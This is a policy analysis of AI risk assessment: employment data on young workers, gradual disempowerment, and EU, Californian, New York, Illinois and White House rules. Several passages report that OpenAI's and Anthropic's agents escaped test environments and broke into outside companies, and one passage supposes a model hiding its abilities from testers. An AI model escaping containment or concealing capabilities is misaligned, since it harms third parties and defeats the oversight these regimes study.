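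Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that redistributing the money makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them, which shifts the problem from the economy to politics. This seems a good explanation of how ordinary citizens would lose influence, but it doesn't explain how the people at the top of the state would lose control. Who ends up with the power hardly matters to whether assessments work, though, because most people lose their influence either way, and assessors who looked at one product at a time would miss it.

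The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is competent and on our side. They argue that the problems emerge slowly, so we can deal with them as they appear, when we will understand them better and have better AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect the companies that profit from the change to use their growing influence to prevent a response. Waiting also works only if people can detect the change and agree on its cause while they still have the power to act.

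### What employment data can detect

Job loss is among the easiest diffuse harms to detect, because employers and governments already keep good records of who has a job.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) estimated a relative decline of 16% after controlling for shocks that affected whole firms. The decline persisted when they excluded technology companies.

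A 19% gap can appear even if none of these young people are out of work. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and then 100 move from the first group to the second. That leaves 900 in exposed jobs and 1,100 in the others, a gap of 18%, with nobody unemployed. The same gap would appear if 180 people in exposed jobs instead lost them and found no other work. The harm is very different in the two cases, so an assessor would also need to know where people went.

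Gizmodo describes an Irish government report that also found changes mainly in hiring and entry, and less in displacement of existing workers. These changes are hard to see in total headcount at first. If a company with 1,000 employees normally hires 100 people a year to replace 100 who leave, a 10% cut in hiring lowers its headcount by only 1% in the first year.

The 19% figure is reliable only if nothing else hurt the exposed jobs more than the less-exposed jobs they are compared with. Something else may have, since many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

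The American think tank EIG (2026) has criticized the AI explanation as flawed, but SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That date could count for or against the AI explanation, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Any fall in hiring that was already under way in the spring must have had another cause.

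The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. It also reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. Surveys of firms' expectations give mixed results. In a euro-area survey described by Banque de France (2026), the manufacturing and service firms that used AI most tended to expect faster growth in employment. But in a survey of some 7,000 French firms reported by Genre and Parpais, firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

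A firm's impact assessment could be accurate and still miss job losses across its industry. Suppose a firm uses AI to win customers and hires 20 people, while its ten competitors each lose a few customers and cut three jobs. The firm's own assessment would show a gain of 20 jobs, although the industry has lost 10.

### What one company's assessment could establish

Suppose a company hired 40 young people into jobs exposed to AI last year and 32 this year. If hiring varied only by chance, a fall of at least this size would happen about one year in five. If 1,000 companies with the same figures pooled their records, the total would fall from 40,000 to 32,000. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of more than about 500, so the pooled records would show clearly that the fall wasn't due to chance. They still wouldn't show whether AI caused it, because all 1,000 companies face the same interest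 rates, which could also have reduced hiring.

A company knows some things that national statisticians don't, including which software it bought, when, and whether a manager cancelled the trainee programme as a result. But its public explanation for job cuts may be unreliable, since DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they had other reasons to make. It would be better for the company to introduce the software in a randomly chosen half of its branches and compare their hiring with the other half's for a year. With enough branches, this would give good evidence of how the software affected hiring at that company.

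If a company hires 8 fewer people because of AI, its impact assessment would not show whether those people found work elsewhere, or whether the industry will have enough experienced staff in fifteen years. The company can account for those 8 jobs, but it can't tell whether they are part of a national problem.

### Who measures the effects on society

Developers could in principle help by publishing what they know about their models' social effects. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored the level of detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

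The difference is partly due to how the researchers found the sources. A developer that published nothing on a subject scored 0, but the search would have missed an outsider who published nothing. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

Outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. They can test a finished model for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy it used or what it paid the people who filtered its training data. Just 8% of developers' reports mentioned those people's working conditions. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, though both averages cover only a few models. Developers evidently could report on this subject but mostly stopped. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often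 run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Even perfect scores would reveal little about diffuse harm. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society, such as inequality and concentrated authority, from their study because these depend on how people use a model. Academic research has a similar bias towards what is easy to test. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles, from 257 papers. About 57% of the measures tested the model, 43% tested its output, and only a quarter looked at how users and outputs interact, with some measures doing more than one of these. Few were designed to catch harms that arise from several parts of a system together, and there was little guidance on how bad a result had to be before somebody should act.

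Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) go further in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, writing that "impact data does not even exist". They say that developers have no incentive to collect such data and that the organisations using the systems often lack the skills or equipment. Both work with Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, and they base this on their experience as auditors rather than on measurement. Taken literally, the quoted statement is too strong, because payroll records are impact data. Existing data mostly seem to lack a link between an outcome and a particular system. The American records show that fewer young people have certain jobs, but not whose software replaced anyone.

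The gap is widest in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Eticas audited a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of abuse or neglect and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty, but the client never released the report. Responsibility is also easy to lose track of, because the developer's documents may be in one country, the training process in a second and the affected children in a third, and everyone can say the duty belongs to someone else.

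### Yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is the nearest thing to a law against diffuse harm. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year the "systemic risks" that come from their design, algorithms or use, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the results.

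The law requires platforms to consider a much broader range of harms than a product safety standard does, including damage to public debate that injures nobody. But each platform assesses only its own service. If a teenager spends 40 minutes a day on each of five platforms, each platform can accurately report moderate use even though the teenager's total is more than three hours a day. The 45-million-user cut-off also works like the materiality limit in the earlier example, since ten platforms with 40 million users each would all fall below it.

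Two provisions of the law could help. A board of national regulators, working with the European Commission, must publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across all the platforms. Approved researchers can also request platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. The yearly report is more limited, because counting how many platforms mention a risk doesn't measure its total size. A researcher with data from all five platforms could add up the teenager's hours.

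### Monitoring whole sectors

Defenders of risk management can reply that a single assessment was never meant to catch such harms, and that other methods can. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that no single bank can see. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends field tests that start small and gradually expand into real settings, as drug trials do, to find side effects that nobody predicted.

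The best evidence for this reply is the employment research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues detected a gap among young workers that no individual employer could have found, and they are tracking it as it widens. Similarly, *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale data on phone use revealed patterns that studies of individual users had missed, and linked heavy use to poor sleep and attention. In both cases, researchers detected the pattern before anyone agreed on its cause or did much about it. These cases show that monitoring can find diffuse harms, but not that it reduces them.

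Hiring tools would be a good place to try a sector-wide assessment. A regulator could run the same 10,000 applications through all the popular tools and count how many applicants nearly every tool rejects. This would reveal the danger of forty employers using the same software, which auditing each employer separately would miss, and it requires no forecast.

The regulator would then need a limit for the whole sector. If society would tolerate $500 million of harm a year from the 1,000 products in the earlier example, each could cause $500,000 on average, a quarter of what it causes now. Somebody would have to divide the total, as governments do when they issue pollution permits. Pollution is easier to divide because a tonne of sulphur dioxide is the same whichever factory emits it. Lost time, lost dignity and lost job prospects have no common unit, and Kaminski's warning that regulators leave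 out what they can't quantify applies here too.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the slowest harms through AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. Some of these are easier to measure than others. Workers' share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so a sustained fall would stand out. But a company could hide how much it had delegated to AI by having a manager sign every decision, and laws can get more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI.

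*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's actual conversations with chatbots for signs of harm, such as a user coming away with a distorted view of reality or making value judgements that aren't really their own. It connects these harms to gradual disempowerment, because teams that let AI distort their values may still outcompete people who work without it. Chatbot companies hold the records needed to track these harms over time, but they might be reluctant to publish the results.

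Good indicators would not settle who should act on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that don't. They conclude that such measures depend on international coordination and nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

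## Laws that attach consequences to risk assessments

A company that finds a serious danger in its own assessment can file the document and carry on. Passing a law won't make the assessor any better at foreseeing harm, but it can determine who else sees the assessment and what happens if the company ignores it. The main regimes in December 2026 do this in very different ways:

| Regime | Who assesses | Who checks | What is published | Who can stop a system | Cost of a breach |
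|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fundamental rights (from December 2027) | Organisation using the system | National authority | A summary, for most public bodies | National authority | Left to each country |
| EU AI Act, most capable models (enforceable since August 2026) | Developer | European Commission | Summaries, where needed | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
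| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developer | State officials | Safety framework, summaries of assessments | Developer only | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | State officials | Much as in California | Developer only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developer | State officials; independent auditors from 2028 | Much as in California | Developer only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
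| White House accord (deadlines from December 2026) | Developer | Auditor the developer hires | A roadmap for controls | Developer only | Nothing |

Most of these rules are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, and two of the state laws have not yet taken effect. Researchers took more than a decade to check the forecasts made under the 1970 US environmental law. For now, we can judge the AI laws only by their design and by how similar rules have worked elsewhere.

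### Europe's fundamental rights assessment

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes certain uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how such a system may affect people's fundamental rights before the organisation first uses it. The organisations must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those people face. They must also explain how humans will oversee the system, what they will do if the harms occur, and how people can complain. They must then send the results to a national authority.

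The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that ranked job applicants with the same software as the retailer would have to carry out the assessment, but the retailer would not, even though the same person might apply to both. The retailer would still have to monitor the software, and the software's maker would have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which at least directs the maker's attention to the applicants' losses as well as its own.

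These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, because the technical standards were running late. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2, 2028.

Metcalf and colleagues wanted assessments to go to a forum that could demand changes. Article 27 partly provides one, because national authorities can order an organisation to correct or withdraw a high-risk system. But an organisation only has to notify the authority, so it can start using the system without waiting for a reply. The Act also sets no level of harm at which the organisation must abandon its plan to use the system. The Act's list of fines omits Article 27 and national law sets the penalty, so a weak assessment may be penalised much more heavily in one country than in another.

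### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the possibility of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior.

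These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Most outside reviewers in other regimes lack such power.

The fines are also large enough to affect a company's calculations. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover, a 3% fine is $600 million. Leaving out the $40 million safeguard that was worth its price to society but not to the company would therefore save money only if the chance of the full fine were below 1 in 15. Under a law with a maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would save $39 million even if it were certain to be caught once.

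Most developers are expected to show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in another way. Before assessing a model, signatories write down how much risk they would accept, and they agree not to release the model if the risk turns out to be higher. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release, and they normally have to let outside evaluators test it.

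This restores the proper order of the risk management cycle by setting the criteria before the results are known. But Khlaaf and West's objection still applies, because the developer proposes the limit. The Commission can challenge a limit that looks too loose, but there is no agreed figure for tolerable catastrophic risk to compare it with.

#### Commitment 8

The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, concentrates on this part, which is called Commitment 8. Its first measure divides the work into four responsibilities:

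- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, for example, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** someone such as a chief risk officer helps those executives and checks on them.
- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the whole arrangement works.

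Under the code, a risk officer who doesn't run research or products should see safety test results, and an auditor should later check whether the company took them into account. The company has to describe this division of responsibilities in its safety framework. If the head of products wants to launch a model and also judges whether a bad test result matters, the launch will probably go ahead.

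Commitment 8 addresses a real weakness, since SaferAI gave seven of twelve developers zero for internal audit. But risk committees that banks set up only to comply with the law didn't make them safer. The commitment's other two measures may therefore matter more than its division of responsibilities. One requires developers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the other requires a healthy risk culture. Inspectors can count an auditor's staff much more easily than they can tell whether engineers feel free to report bad news. The European Commission report nevertheless gives a detailed checklist only for the division of responsibilities, on the grounds that this measure most needs clarification.

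### The Commission's first test

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have given the Commission its first chance to use these powers, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. The Commission sent both companies requests for information that month. According to Stanciuc, it wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, but the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

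It isn't clear that the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents got out during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but it may still apply here. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and nobody planned the agents' attacks on real companies. If it does apply, a developer could be required to give the Commission a thorough assessment of a model it sells, but nothing about a dangerous test of a model it hasn't released. The law would then have the same gap as the developers' own frameworks.

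### California turns promises into duties

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

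Most importantly, a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. The Midas Project relied on this when it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. In a voluntary system, that reply would have ended the matter, but now the state's attorney general can ask a court to decide what the passage means.

However, the law holds a developer to a promise only until the developer changes it. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if its filters stop less than 99.9% of dangerous requests. If it finds that they stop 99% and releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. It could probably release the model legally by first changing "99.9%" to "adequate", as long as it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Citizens would at least find out about the change. But a cautious lawyer would recommend a vague word like "adequate"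 from the start, much as Selbst predicts.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft with yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow. The audits didn't survive. A later California Legislature analysis lists other changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Three of these changes bear directly on the problems that the agent incidents exposed:

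- Certain kinds of incident became reportable only if they result in harm. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a similar event might not have to be reported. Yet other developers learned a lot from OpenAI's decision to disclose it.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, whose staff were well placed to notice the mistake.
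- Assessments of models that a company uses internally no longer have to be public. The state gets a confidential summary.

The secrecy in the last change is defensible, because Kaminski and Selbst both describe the fear that publication makes companies less frank. But the public then has to rely on the state's emergency office to read the summaries carefully and act on them. New York City's lax enforcement of Local Law 144 shows that the office might not do so.

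### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have set a limit on the risk itself, though a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor and legislators removed the ban when they brought the law closer to California's.

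Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the earlier laws by requiring large frontier developers to undergo audits by independent third parties. Advocates had failed to get such audits into either of the earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Whistleblower protection and a duty to file information with the state begin on January 1, 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

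Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. An audit of this kind might well have caught Anthropic's unsealed test environment if the auditor had tried to reach the internet from inside it. Audits answer the objection that nobody can verify a self-assessment, but the company still chooses the standard, so one with a weak framework can follow it perfectly and pass. The auditors will also want to be hired again, and there may be few of them at first. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of large platforms, so before its own audits begin, Illinois could study how auditors there have behaved.

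#### Harms outside the state laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the official text of SB 315, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It lists the kinds of conduct that count, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. California's definition is very similar.

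The words "single incident" exclude diffuse harm. If a model contributed to 1,000 separate frauds costing $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit. The slow loss of trainee radiologists' skills falls outside the definition too. The word "foreseeable" narrows the definition further, because a company can argue that it had no duty to assess a danger nobody had thought of. Kolt's black swans are dangers of this kind. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and could include some gradual harms. But the Commission receives one report per model, so it can easily miss effects that arise from many developers' models together.

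MultiState reports that only the attorneys general can enforce these state laws, so victims can't sue under them. An injured person would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and face the difficulties of proof that Kaminski describes. A published framework might help by showing what the company knew.

Even with these gaps, the state laws may have effects well beyond those states. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together act as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

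### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen promises rather than laws. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

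This looks a lot like Commitment 8. The accord is clearer than European law in one respect, because it explicitly covers training and asks companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the first deadline is December 31, by which each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before any auditing had begun.

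Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord's advantage is speed, since six companies may have auditors a year before Illinois starts to require them. It also gives journalists a list of promises to check. But companies that break these promises lose only their reputation. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

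### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to do that and more. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

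To illustrate the effect of the waiting period, suppose a new generation of models takes eight months to build, and each generation then builds its successor in half the time. Ten generations would take 16 months altogether, and the last few would arrive within days of each other, too quickly for any outside tester to keep up. A three-month wait before each of the nine later generations would stretch the process to 43 months and guarantee at least three months for testing each time. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In this example, that would extend the 16 months only to about 20.

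The wait partly addresses Mowshowitz's worry about sudden jumps, because assessors would have time to study a much stronger model before it was used to develop the next one. They would still need tests that could reveal the danger, and a model that hid its abilities for all three months would pass them.

The power to block training matters more for the third condition, a binding limit. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it feared falling behind less careful rivals, and a law that restrained them all would remove much of that reason. Such a law would not restrain companies outside its jurisdiction, which is why Amodei also wants coordination with China. The government would also need to decide how much risk justifies blocking a training run. Because risk modelling is poor, it would often have to act on models' capabilities and rough judgement.

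### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually describes a regulator that serves the industry it is supposed to control, but here it suggests that Anthropic, a leading company, is asking for rules that suit it and burden its competitors.

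This argument has some merit. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. Anthropic has already started working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Edelman's research on discrimination law is also a reason to be wary when companies help define what compliance means.

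The charge is less convincing for the waiting period. If every developer has to wait 90 days, the leader keeps its lead over the others but loses ground to any foreign company the law doesn't reach. A firm that wanted only to protect its position would probably ask for something else. Congress could also exempt smaller companies, as California does, and prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators.

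Self-regulation also has a capture problem. Under the accord the White House brokered, the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Their standards can't legally shut out a competitor, as a badly written law could, but the companies would be writing the rules for their own conduct, with no legislature to overrule them.
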